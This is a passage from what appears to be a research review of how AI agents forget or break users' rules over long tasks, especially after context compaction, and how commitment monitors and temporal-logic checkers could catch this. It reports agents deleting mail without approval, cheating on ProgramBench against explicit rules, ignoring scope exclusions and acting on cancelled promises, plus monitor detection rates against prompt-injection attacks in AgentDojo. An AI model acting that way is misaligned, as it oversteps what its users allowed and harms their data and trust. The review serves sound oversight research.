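Most of these experiments test rules that apply to every answer. An instruction like "Send Alice a summary within an hour of finishing" is different because the agent has to remember it while doing something else and then act at the right moment. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) simulated a week in which agents worked on an ongoing activity while deciding whether any postponed task was due. It tested eight models in eight configurations. The best agent, based on GPT-5.4, reached an F1 score of 65.1%.

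The F1 score combines precision P, here the share of the agent's actions that were actually due, with recall R, the share of due tasks that it carried out:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

An agent loses points both for missing a task and for acting when nothing is due, so the score does not mean that it forgot 35% of its tasks. The result is still poor for an assistant that has to keep appointments. No single strategy worked best for every model.

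It also limits what we can conclude from Gamage's incident number. The model had to include that number in every reply, so each reply gave it another example to copy. A summary due only once provides no such examples, so models may follow requirements of this kind much less reliably.

### Gradual, sudden and absent decline

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for gradual decline. It tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations, using constraints on style and format taken from real chats and excluding those that models tend to satisfy without being told. When the user gave one constraint at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the decline was at most 12%. Average accuracy fell by 38% when the user gave three constraints at the start, and by 63% when the user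 added three one at a time.

When the user replaced the old constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to its initial level, even late in the conversation, but then fell again, faster than before. A long context evidently does not stop a model from following a new instruction. But when a conversation exceeded the model's context window, the software dropped the oldest messages, so some of the decline may have occurred because the instructions were no longer in context.

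The decline is larger with three constraints partly because there are more rules to break. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a single short essay, and by 80 rules none of them produced an essay that followed every rule. Even a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 80 in fewer than 2% of its essays.

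Evidence from working agents is less regular. McMillan ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code with an instruction file that told the agent to begin every function (a named block of code) with the comment "// @tracked". In the main set of sessions, the odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each function the agent wrote. That rate would reduce 70% compliance to about 50% after 15 more functions. Compliance fell even though the instruction was a requirement rather than a prohibition, and even though the agent's own code contained a growing number of copies of the comment to imitate.

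The trend differed greatly between tasks. When the agent built an analytics page, the odds that it added the comment fell by about 17% per function, but when it added a login system, there was no overall trend. Among sessions with at least one omission, half had their first omission by the fourth function. After the first omission, the agent still added the comment to 55% of functions. McMillan designed the study to answer other questions, noticed the decline while analysing the data, and recommends replicating the finding before relying on it.

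An early shift followed by little further change also appears in real work. Ding and colleagues copied 57 long sessions, mostly programming, at different points and asked the model in each copy unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. By the first tenth of the session, the model was giving more personal opinions and fewer disclaimers, and this change in tone weakened slightly afterwards. The study measured tone rather than obedience, and the size of the change depended heavily on which model did the judging. Newer models were not uniformly steadier. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted the most and GPT-6 hardly at all.

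Gradual decline is therefore most likely when a rule goes against a model's habits and the agent produces the same kind of output many times, or when arguments against the rule accumulate in its context. A sudden change is more likely after a specific event, such as a user asking for improvements or an agent taking over work from an agent that has already drifted. Lee and colleagues add the case where an agent can no longer finish without breaking a rule. Many recent models show no measurable decline when they have one clear rule for a dozen turns or one clear goal for 30 steps.

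A failure rate can be stable but high, and a program that looks only for a trend would miss the problem. For example, an assistant that exceeds the word limit in one reply out of ten from its first day has not drifted, but over a month it could send as many overlong replies as one that slowly got worse.

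## Which instructions are lost when an agent's context is summarised?

An agent may break a rule that is still in its context, but once compaction removes the rule, the agent will comply only if it would have acted that way anyway. Several studies from 2026 measured this loss, with widely different results. One found that summaries kept 17% of users' constraints, and another found that they kept 81%.

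### From history to summary

During compaction, the agent pauses while a language model called the compactor summarises its history. The compactor is often the same model that runs the agent. Compaction can start long before the context window is full. According to *Slipstream* (2026), Anthropic recommends a trigger of 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks. Developers can also keep the latest turns word for word, but this protects only recent instructions (Anthropic, *Compaction overview*).

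The compactor has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. *KVMem* (2026) expresses this problem formally. If C is the compactor, there can be two different histories H₁ and H₂ such that

C(H₁) = C(H₂).

Suppose the user said "delete nothing until I approve" in one conversation but not in another, and both are summarised as "Sorting the inbox, 200 messages left." The agent then receives the same text either way and has no basis for behaving differently.

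Goals survive summarisation better than rules, partly because of how developers instruct the compactor. In one compaction prompt, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, Anthropic asks for a summary that lets the agent "continue to make progress towards solving the task" but does not mention the user's rules. To resume sorting an inbox, an agent needs to know which messages it has already sorted, but it can resume without knowing that it must not delete any. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that compactors drop rules because an agent needs them "only to continue correctly". They add that an agent can usually reread traces of its progress in files, while a rule may exist only in the conversation.

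Wang and colleagues' compactors summarised histories of 100,000 tokens in about 350 to 860 tokens, and histories of 10,000 tokens in roughly the same number.

Users cannot always check what a summary contains. OpenAI's compaction service for developers returns an encrypted item that people are not meant to read. However, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on the company's forum, quotes documentation saying that the service keeps all earlier user messages word for word and compacts only the rest. Under that design, a user's rule would stay in the context, although the agent could still overlook it.

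### The inbox experiment

To reproduce Summer Yue's accident, Wang and colleagues filled a mailbox with 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. They asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, but not to act until told. The software compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens, before the agent could finish. A script then told the agent to continue, with phrases such as "Keep going", but never approved a deletion.

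The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted at least one email in 30 of 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the rule (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

These 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, five that kept the rule and 15 that lost it. The researchers continued each summary with five different phrases, so the sessions are weaker evidence than 100 independent ones would be. The experiment also had no comparison group of agents that continued past 100,000 tokens without compaction. Some of the increase could therefore reflect the stage of the task, since an agent that has read most of an inbox is closer to acting on it. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the difference between sessions with and without the rule was large.

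A summary can also change the task itself. In one session, the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had only asked for suggestions. The agent then deleted ten emails.

### How much survives one summary?

Wang and colleagues also ran a much larger test. They wrote 15 constraints and added them, one at a time, to the first user message of long histories of chats, tasks with many tool calls, and web research. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each summary still stated the constraint. On average, about 17% of the constraints survived. The table gives the percentage for each compactor.

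| Compactor | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
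| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The 17% average combines very different methods. Keeping only the last five turns almost guarantees the loss of a constraint from the first message, while LLMLingua-2 only deletes words that it rates as unimportant. The open-weight models that wrote summaries kept about 9% of constraints on average. GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50%, even though its histories were more than twice as long (220,000 tokens compared with 100,000).

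The Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, has a section for constraints and preferences. This helped considerably in tool use and research but not in chat. The chat histories were the hardest for most compactors, probably because the researchers had assembled each one from about 128 separate conversations. A compactor could easily treat a rule from the first conversation as applying only to that conversation. Adding an explicit request to preserve users' constraints to the Anthropic prompt raised retention in chat from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3, but most constraints were still lost.

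Compaction also loses more constraints when the history is longer. In tool use, retention reached about 90% when the history was only 10,000 tokens long. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, it was 59% at 50,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000. Constraints near the start of the history, where people tend to put them, were lost more often than later ones. At 100,000 tokens, the same compactor kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. Wang and colleagues think retention depends on a constraint's distance from the compaction prompt, which comes at the end of the history. Halving the history supports this, since it raised retention by 23 percentage points for constraints in the first message but only one point for those in the last.

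Losing the text of a constraint had a clear effect on behaviour. In a test with six of the constraints, gpt-oss-120b, which could write freely or call tools, complied in 73.4% of cases when the full history contained the constraint. Compliance fell to 31.8% after compaction, close to the 27.8% measured when the model never received the constraint. The model also disobeyed in 26.6% of cases with the full history, so a history of 100,000 tokens causes a good deal of disobedience even without summarisation.

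### Rules against cheating and limits on scope

Salle and colleagues studied agents that compacted their own work many times. In ProgramBench, one of their tests, an agent receives a program that it can run but not read, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The first message contains three rules: the agent must not copy the original, must not use the internet and must write its own implementation. Although the compaction prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, on average 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth.

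The models differed greatly. The table covers all summaries, early and late.

| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

These differences probably exaggerate the growth from 0.92 to 2.65. When context was compacted at 160,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about five times per run across the study's benchmarks, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. Most of the late summaries must therefore come from the two GPT models, which lose more rules in general.

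Salle and colleagues studied 44 coding sessions with real users from a collection called SWE-chat. A language model extracted 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction and judged that 81% of them survived in the next summary. Summaries lost only 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as "don't touch the login page". A second judge, from another company, put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19% but found the same contrast. An agent can often recover a feature requirement from the code it has already written, but the code rarely shows what the agent was supposed to leave alone.

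### Do lost rules lead to violations?

An agent that has lost a rule may never have a reason to break it, or may have broken it already. Salle and colleagues state that cheating in ProgramBench began before the first compaction, so lost rules cannot explain why it started. Their counts support this for Claude Opus 4.6, which broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 cheating runs, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 1 of 11 and GPT-5.3-Codex in none of 10. Most of the other violations by the two GPT models came after a summary that had omitted the rule. Their summaries omit most rules anyway, so this timing is weak evidence that the omissions caused the violations.

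The researchers compared how often agents broke rules that a summary had omitted and rules it had kept. Agents broke an omitted rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a kept rule in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). Of the constraints that became relevant again in the SWE-chat sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 omitted ones (29%) and 26 of the 137 kept ones (19%). Both differences could easily be due to chance.

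*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides much stronger evidence, because every agent in its experiment had an opportunity to break its rule. Each of nine tasks began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company or never spending more than $100. After some unrelated work, the agent received a request, and the most natural way to fulfil it was to break the rule. A program then checked whether the agent's tool call broke the rule, for example by reading the recipient's address.

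None of the seven models broke the rule when they had the full history, which included it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of episodes, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Models that had never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes, so the rate after compaction was roughly two thirds of the rate without the rule.

The violation rate was 0% when the summary still contained the rule and 38% when it did not. Those figures include tests in which Chen manipulated the history, but a check of 81 compaction episodes gave almost the same result, with no violations in the 18 episodes where the rule survived and a 40% violation rate in the 63 where it did not. Chen also edited summaries by hand. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule when it had a full history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of episodes when the summary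 omitted it, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. The missing text quite clearly caused the violations, at least in that model.

Losing a rule mattered most when the model would not have followed it on its own. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for ordinary company policies but by only 6 for safety rules such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, since models often refuse such requests anyway. An inbox user's constraints are mostly ordinary ones, such as keeping replies under 100 words, which training would not lead a model to do for that particular user.

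Where the rule appeared also mattered. Violations did not increase when it was in the system message, which holds the developer's instructions and which software often does not compact. They rose by 50 points when the same rule was a user's instruction, so rules that users type into the chat are less protected than the developer's.

### The compactor and the agent

GLM-5.1's perfect score could mean that it is a careful agent or that it writes careful summaries. To separate the two, Chen had three models write summaries and then gave each model's summaries to all three models acting as the agent. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of 15 episodes that had a violation. The only rules in these episodes were company policies.

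| Compactor | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM broke the rule in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's or Claude's. All three agents did well with GLM's summaries, so GLM's good result came mostly from what its summaries contained.

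Violations depended on the agent as well as the compactor, although Chen concludes that only the compactor matters. Given DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 14 of 15 episodes and Claude in 5. Some agents are evidently more cautious than others when a rule is missing. The compactor still had the larger effect overall, so a developer who uses a cheaper model to write the summaries may make a good agent much less obedient.

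The studies' violation rates differ partly because some agents had more occasion to break the rules than others. After losing the rule, agents broke it in 37% of Wang and colleagues' inbox sessions, about 40% of Chen's episodes and 29% of the relevant cases in SWE-chat, but only 0.6% of the ProgramBench cases. Wang and colleagues' agent was already working on deletions, and Chen's requests led directly to the forbidden action. The ProgramBench figure covers every rule after every compaction, including the many stretches when the agent had no reason to go online or copy anything.

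### Why do retention rates range from 17% to 81%?

Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted as a constraint. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints were feature requirements, which Wang and colleagues would mostly treat as part of the goal. Excluding them lowers retention in SWE-chat from 81% to about 74%. Retention is about 64% for scope exclusions and instructions about how to work, which is still far above 17%.

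The constraints also came from different sources. Wang and colleagues placed each of theirs once, at the start of an unrelated history. Real users give rules that concern the work at hand, and they or the agent may repeat them. But realistic constraints alone do not close the gap, since Wang and colleagues' best compactor kept only 28.6% of the constraints they had collected from GitHub.

The choice of model probably matters more. In ProgramBench, every model had the same software, compaction prompt and three rules, yet Claude Opus 4.6's summaries kept 83% of the rules and GPT-5.3-Codex's kept 9%. This difference is larger than the gap between 17% and 81%. The SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code, whereas Wang and colleagues' average comes mostly from small open-weight models and simple deletion methods.

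Context length only partly explains the losses. It strongly affects how many rules any one compactor keeps, but Claude Opus 4.6 kept most of the rules in histories of at least 160,000 tokens, longer than most of those in Wang and colleagues' test. A coding session about a single project is also easier to summarise than a hundred unrelated chats.

The judging standards also differed. Wang and colleagues' judge required the summary to state the constraint as an instruction, while the judge for SWE-chat also accepted a summary that clearly implied it. Salle and colleagues' second judge lowered retention by only about five points, so a stricter standard would probably not bring retention down from 81% to close to 17%.

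*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found a rate between the two, with compaction destroying 54% of a project's constraints without any error message. With a strong model and a coherent task, one summary will probably keep most constraints but lose about a third of those that limit what the agent may do or how it works. A small model running locally is likely to lose most of them.

### How sudden losses accumulate

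Long tasks can involve dozens of compactions, and each new summary builds on the one before it. Once a summary has omitted a rule, later compactors never see it, so the rule is gone unless the user or the agent states it again. If each summary keeps a rule with probability p, independently of the others, the rule survives n summaries with probability

pⁿ.

If each summary kept a constraint 81% of the time, the SWE-chat average, the constraint would have a 35% chance of surviving five summaries. A scope exclusion, kept 63% of the time, would have a 10% chance.

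Real losses seem to accumulate more slowly than this. In ProgramBench, about 69% of the rules survived the first compaction. If every later compaction had kept the same share, less than 3% would have been left after the tenth, but about 36% were. Some of the difference arises because a few models lose almost all the rules early while others continue to lose few. A rule that survives the first compaction may also be more likely to survive later ones, because it is now part of a short text and perhaps of a list that the next compactor copies.

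The decline is still substantial. In Chen's experiment, the violation rate rose from 0% without compaction to 78% after four rounds. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) compacted conversations three times, reducing the text to about a sixth each time and adding a new conversation of similar length between rounds. Only 36.3% of the user's corrections about how to do things survived, which is equivalent to keeping about 71% in each round.

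Compacting earlier may not help much. A summary of a shorter history keeps a larger share of the instructions, but the agent needs more summaries to cover the same work. Applying the simple formula to Wang and colleagues' tool-use results gives nearly the same retention for every schedule: 36% with one compaction at 100,000 tokens, 35% with two at 50,000 (0.59²), and 35% with ten at 10,000 (0.9¹⁰). Early compaction would retain more than this if rules that survive one summary are more likely to survive the next, but Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, note that researchers almost never measure repeated compaction, although agents do it all the time.

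They also predict that errors will grow faster than the number of compactions if the agent cannot recover what a summary left out, and will stay flat if it can. For rules, access to the old text may not be enough, because an agent that has lost a prohibition has no reason to look for it, whereas one that has forgotten where it saved a file will notice the problem and search for the file.

An agent loses each rule suddenly, when a new summary omits it. But an agent with several rules usually loses them at different times, so the number still in force falls step by step. The inbox assistant might lose the word limit in its first summary, the instruction about Alice's summary in the third and the ban on deletions in the sixth. The user would notice longer replies on Monday, a missing email on Wednesday and deleted messages on Friday. This is drift because violations become more common as the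 task goes on, even though the assistant doesn't get gradually worse at following any one rule.

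## Which of these failures would a commitment monitor detect?

A commitment monitor keeps its own copy of the user's rules, so it can still report violations after compaction has removed those rules from the agent's context. But a report is of limited use if it comes after the agent has deleted the mail, and some failures don't violate any of the rules.

The table relates six failures to the life cycle of a commitment. The outside record is the monitor's list of commitments, and the agent's record is whatever rules remain in its context or notes.

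| Failure | Commitment state or operation | What the monitor must observe | Detected before or after harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent recalls a rule but breaks it | Detached, then violated | The action and any approval | Before, if the monitor checks each call before it runs; otherwise after |
| A summary drops a rule | Detached in the outside record, missing from the agent's | The summary, or the agent's own list of its rules | Before, if a program compares the records; otherwise only when a violation follows |
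| The agent never acts on a promise | Detached, then violated at the deadline | A clock and the promised action | Usually after; before, if the agent could not act or scheduled nothing |
| The agent carries out a released promise | Terminated, with no later change | Who released the promise, and the later action | Never, unless the user's message also created a prohibition |
| The agent reinterprets a constraint | Detached in the outside record, weaker in the agent's | The content of both versions | Before, if the weaker version is in writing; otherwise when the agent acts |
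| A vague constraint slowly erodes | Satisfied again and again | A judgement of every output | After, and often late |

When an agent recalls a rule but breaks it, the monitor can detect the violation from the agent's actions and the user's approvals alone. It can also prevent the harm if the software submits each tool call for checking before running it. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a system that intercepts a pending call, checks it against the agent's earlier actions and a written specification, and runs it only if the check succeeds.

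If an agent never acts on a promise, it makes no tool call for the monitor to intercept, so the monitor normally has to wait for the deadline. But if the assistant tells the user that Alice will get her summary at ten and schedules nothing, the monitor can raise an alarm at the end of that turn. In *Empty Commitments*, open-weight models with a scheduler failed to use it for 7.6% of the promises that required it, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figure was 1.2%. Tang and colleagues checked only whether the agent had called a suitable tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day would have passed their check.

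Software can also look for missing actions before the agent finishes. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) presents an engine for in-car assistants that estimates how the assistant's proposed actions would change its environment, then works out which further actions the policy requires. A similar check on the inbox could run just before the assistant reports that it has finished, and would find that Alice's summary is missing. Where there are no formal rules, a language model might be able to find the missing actions. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) introduces a test of whether guard models, which check other models' behaviour for safety problems, can identify what a coding agent has left undone when it stops. In some runs the agent has left nothing undone, so the test also measures false alarms.

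Carrying out a released promise exposes a gap in the life cycle. Once the user releases the assistant, the commitment is terminated, and no later event changes its state. If the user writes "don't send Alice the summary after all" and the assistant sends it anyway, a monitor that recorded only a release has no violation to report. It should record two operations, the release and a new prohibition:

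S(assistant, user, true, ¬summary sent, user asks for the summary again).

"Don't bother with the summary" is harder to classify, because it may mean that the summary is optional rather than forbidden. Carrying out a cancelled promise is a common mistake among smaller models. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, some of them acknowledged a cancellation and then carried out the promise a few turns later.

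### When the two records disagree

A violation monitor is silent between the moment an agent loses a rule and the moment it breaks that rule. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, define a condition that can fail as soon as the rule is lost. Two parties are aligned when the debtor infers every commitment that the creditor infers. If I(x) is everything that agent x can infer from the messages it has sent and received, alignment requires that, for every debtor x and creditor y,

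C(x, y, r, u) ∈ I(y) ⇒ C(x, y, r, u) ∈ I(x).

Chopra and Singh studied messages that cross in transit. Suppose a bookseller offers a customer a book for $12, hears nothing and repeats the offer while the customer's rejection is in transit. The seller receives the rejection last and concludes that the offer is over, while the customer receives the second offer last and concludes that it stands. Neither has broken a promise, but the customer expects a book that the seller does not expect to deliver. Under one of the paper's rules, a repeated offer has no effect if the same commitment has existed before, so both sides conclude that the offer is over. Chopra and Singh prove that their full set of rules keeps agents aligned if messages arrive reliably and in order.

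The proof also assumes that each agent draws its conclusions from every message it has sent or received. After compaction, an agent draws them from a summary. The user can still infer the ban on deletions from the message they typed that morning, but the assistant can no longer infer it from the summary.

In the inbox log, the assistant deleted message m2 without approval at 9:25. If compaction had removed the ban at 9:22, the two kinds of check would have behaved as follows.

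| Time | Event | Outside record for m2 | Agent's record for m2 | Violation monitor | Comparison of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | User forbids deletions | Detached | Present | Silent | Silent |
| 9:22 | Compaction drops the ban | Detached | Missing | Silent | Alarm |
| 9:25 | Assistant deletes m2 | Violated | Missing | Alarm | Alarm |

Three minutes is plenty of time for software to put a sentence back into the context, and in a longer task the gap could be hours. Agents that had lost a rule often broke it in Chen's episodes but very rarely in ProgramBench, so the alarm does not mean that a violation will follow. Alerting the user every time would soon become a nuisance, but having the software restore the rule does little harm even when it is unnecessary.

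To make the comparison, a program needs access to the agent's record. It can read the summary, unless the provider encrypts it, or ask the agent to list its rules in a copy of the conversation. Asking produces some false alarms, because models sometimes obey rules that they fail to restate. The program should also wait until the agent has received the user's latest message, just as Chopra and Singh test alignment only when no message is in transit. Otherwise an instruction that the user types during a pass would look like a lost rule.

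Their definition covers only the commitments that the creditor infers. If the debtor alone infers one, they write, "no harm is done". That is reasonable for a seller who is prepared to honour an offer the buyer has forgotten, but less so for an assistant that still believes it owes Alice a summary after the user has cancelled it, perhaps because the summary contains something confidential. For an assistant, the comparison should therefore also cover commitments that only the debtor infers.

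The monitor should also compare what the rules require. Suppose the user said "delete nothing until I approve" and the summary contains "ask before deleting anything important". A search for the word "deleting" would find a rule and report no problem. In the formal theory, the user and agent are not aligned, because the user infers a commitment about every message and the agent infers a weaker one about important messages only. Something like this happened in Wang and colleagues' inbox, where a summary turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting mail. If an agent reinterprets a rule without writing down the new version, the comparison misses the change and the monitor has to rely on the agent's actions.

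### Rules that the agent remembers and breaks

Alignment depends on what two parties infer, not on what they do. An assistant that can recite the 100-word limit is aligned with its user even if it sends a 130-word reply. Zhu and Yuan's models could still restate the rule after most of their failures, so a program that only compared records would have missed those cases.

Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, measured a closely related gap. Four open-weight models solved 816 puzzles about scheduling events, seating guests or matching people to attributes. Each puzzle lasted four to ten turns, and each turn added one to three constraints, such as that Bob is not free on Tuesday. The software collected the constraints in a list, L, and a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, made two checks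 after each answer A:

- Is L consistent with itself?
- Is A consistent with L?

If an answer failed either check, the model received feedback and up to two more attempts. In 98.1% to 100% of the remaining errors, the list was consistent but the answer violated it. For Qwen3-8B, this was true of all 3,970 errors. A program that checked only the list would have accepted almost every wrong answer.

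The experiment does not establish Kawada's claim that forgetting caused these errors. Every puzzle had a solution, so the list could become contradictory only through a mistake in extracting the constraints, and the near-100% figures partly reflect how rarely that happened. The puzzles also differed in difficulty. With feedback, gpt-oss-120b was right in 87.2% of scheduling turns and 36.3% of seating turns. A model can fail to find a valid seating for eight people even when it is given every constraint. Whatever the cause, a monitor has to check the answer as well as the list.

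Checking outputs works only if the commitment has a definite test. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B exceeded a word limit in its second and third turns as conflicting requests about style piled up, then complied again after a reminder. A word counter would have caught this at the second turn. With an instruction like "keep it professional", a judge might accept each of twenty replies even though each is slightly more casual than the one before, so the monitor would mark all twenty commitments satisfied and report nothing. Scoring each reply would preserve the trend for a statistical test, but the test may have only a few turns in which to find it. In Kruthof's experiment on research proposals, the auditor had flagged a departure by the second turn in 72% of the runs it classified as drifting under pressure, and by the third turn in 95%. However, it flagged something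 in every run under pressure, so the early flags may partly reflect its strictness.

### Would an ordinary temporal-logic rule do as well?

Temporal logic can already express the ban on deletions, and programs that check logs against such rules have existed for years, so one could object that debtors, creditors and life cycles add nothing.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested the simpler approach on recorded runs of language model agents. They used MonPoly, an existing monitor for a temporal logic that can refer to particular objects and to elapsed time. One of their rules was

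□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a)),

where □ means "always" and ◆ means "at some earlier time". If an agent destroys an object, someone must have approved it beforehand. For one user and one fixed rule, this does the same work as the commitment. Both monitors would raise the alarm at 9:25 when the assistant deletes m2, and both would need the same log of approvals.

The results depend heavily on that log. Five rules of this form covered actions such as deletions, payments and sending data out. In AgentDojo, a test where attackers hide instructions in text that an agent reads, the rules raised an alarm in 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. The AgentDojo user writes one message and then leaves the agent to work, so no approval could ever appear in the log, and the rules flagged every risky type of action. A commitment monitor would have had the same difficulty, since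 it too would treat every unapproved deletion as a violation. Approvals do appear in other data, such as τ-bench, a customer-service test whose policy requires agents to ask before changing anything. There, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contained an approval before the change.

The rules raised fewer false alarms when they could use relevant history in the log. In banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general payment rule with one that flagged only payments to payees absent from earlier account records. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, though there were only 25 such runs, and detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The general rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful AgentDojo attacks, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in the rest. These agents were hijacked, so the percentages do not carry over to agents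 that drift by themselves.

With several people, the rule above has no place for who gave the approval. If a colleague writes "go ahead and delete those", the log contains an approval, but from someone who may have no right to give it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* defines the people with standing over a commitment c, which the agent owes to y, as

St(c) = {y} ∪ {z : y named z to decide on c} ∪ {z : the operator's policy lets z release c}.

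An engineer could add this to the temporal rule:

delete(e) → ◆ (approved(z, e) ∧ z ∈ St(c)).

The user might authorize a colleague on Monday and withdraw that authority on Tuesday, so the full rule must also check whether z had authority at the time of the approval. Temporal logic can express this too. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) contains a comparable rule for an agent that arranges medical evacuations, under which authority for one casualty does not count for another.

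A sufficiently detailed temporal rule could therefore detect any violation that a commitment monitor detects. The advantage of commitments is that creditor, release and delegation are defined once for all commitments, whereas an engineer using temporal logic alone has to write the exceptions into each formula. Kekatos and colleagues similarly favor temporal logic over hand-written code because code could perform the same checks, but someone would have to rewrite them for every application.

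The advantage grows when instructions change. Suppose that at 9:00 the user forbids all deletions, at 10:00 allows the assistant to delete newsletters, and at 10:05 excludes the bank's newsletters from that permission. With temporal logic alone, someone has to rewrite the formula twice and decide how each version applies to earlier events. A commitment monitor records a release at 10:00 and a new prohibition at 10:05, so it classifies deleting a bank newsletter at 10:03 as permitted. Under Chopra and Singh's rules, the new prohibition needs its own identifier, because repeating a commitment that the creditor has already released has no effect. The record also distinguishes a promise the assistant kept from one the user waived, while a plain temporal rule reports no violation in either case.

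Delegation is another reason to record who owes what. If the assistant hands the newsletters to a sub-agent and forgets to mention the bank, a temporal rule that covers every agent's deletions will still catch the mistake, but only at the first deletion. Chopra and Singh require two messages for a delegation. The old debtor asks the new one to take over, and the new debtor then creates its own commitment to the creditor. The old debtor stays committed unless it also cancels. If the sub-agent never creates a commitment about the bank's newsletters, a commitment monitor can detect the omission before the sub-agent deletes anything, and the main assistant is still answerable to the user.

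### Has anyone run such a monitor on language models?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used a formal commitment monitor to check the recorded actions of language model agents against a user's constraints. The possible advantages over temporal logic are therefore inferred from the formalism and have not been measured.

*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the closest system to a commitment monitor, built for teams of up to sixteen agents. When one agent delegates a task to another, the software creates a commitment with nine possible states, such as requested, agreed, executing and discharged. It uses fixed rules to reject some moves, including starting work before both agents have agreed and reopening a discharged commitment. An agent that delegates part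 of its work remains responsible for the whole.

Removing the life cycle lowered the task score of GPT-5.4 agents from 72.8 to 56.6. A second score, for reporting failures, responding to them, recovering and completing the work, fell from 82.8 to 47.8. Explicit states evidently helped these agents coordinate. But their commitments were tasks the agents gave one another, and the delegating agent, itself a language model, judged whether the work was complete. Nguyen and colleagues also used the mechanism to find harmful behaviour in recorded runs. Its F1 score was 73.8%, compared with 71.1% for the best specialised guard model. They do not explain how the life cycle contributed to those judgements.

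Other recent work includes some of what a commitment monitor would need. *TraceGrant* (2026) marks each of an agent's obligations as pending, active, verified or waived, and updates these labels as evidence arrives. *GenCoord* (2026) checks whether agents that act in a physical or simulated world carry out the commitments they make to one another. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) follows each piece of work through a team of agents until it is accepted or rejected. *Agents as Software* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a monitor whose state would include the user's constraints and the agent's commitments.

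### A story-writing test with a ledger

The most direct attempt to audit a model's output against recorded commitments comes from interactive fiction. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turns 100 film synopses into games in which one model narrates the story and another plays a character who tries to derail it. Each game starts with a ledger of about 17 facts and a fixed list of about 12 commitments. The commitments include conditions that must stay true ("the player remains undercover until exposed"), events that must happen in a certain order, and goals the story must reach. These resemble maintenance commitments, conditional prohibitions and achievement commitments, respectively.

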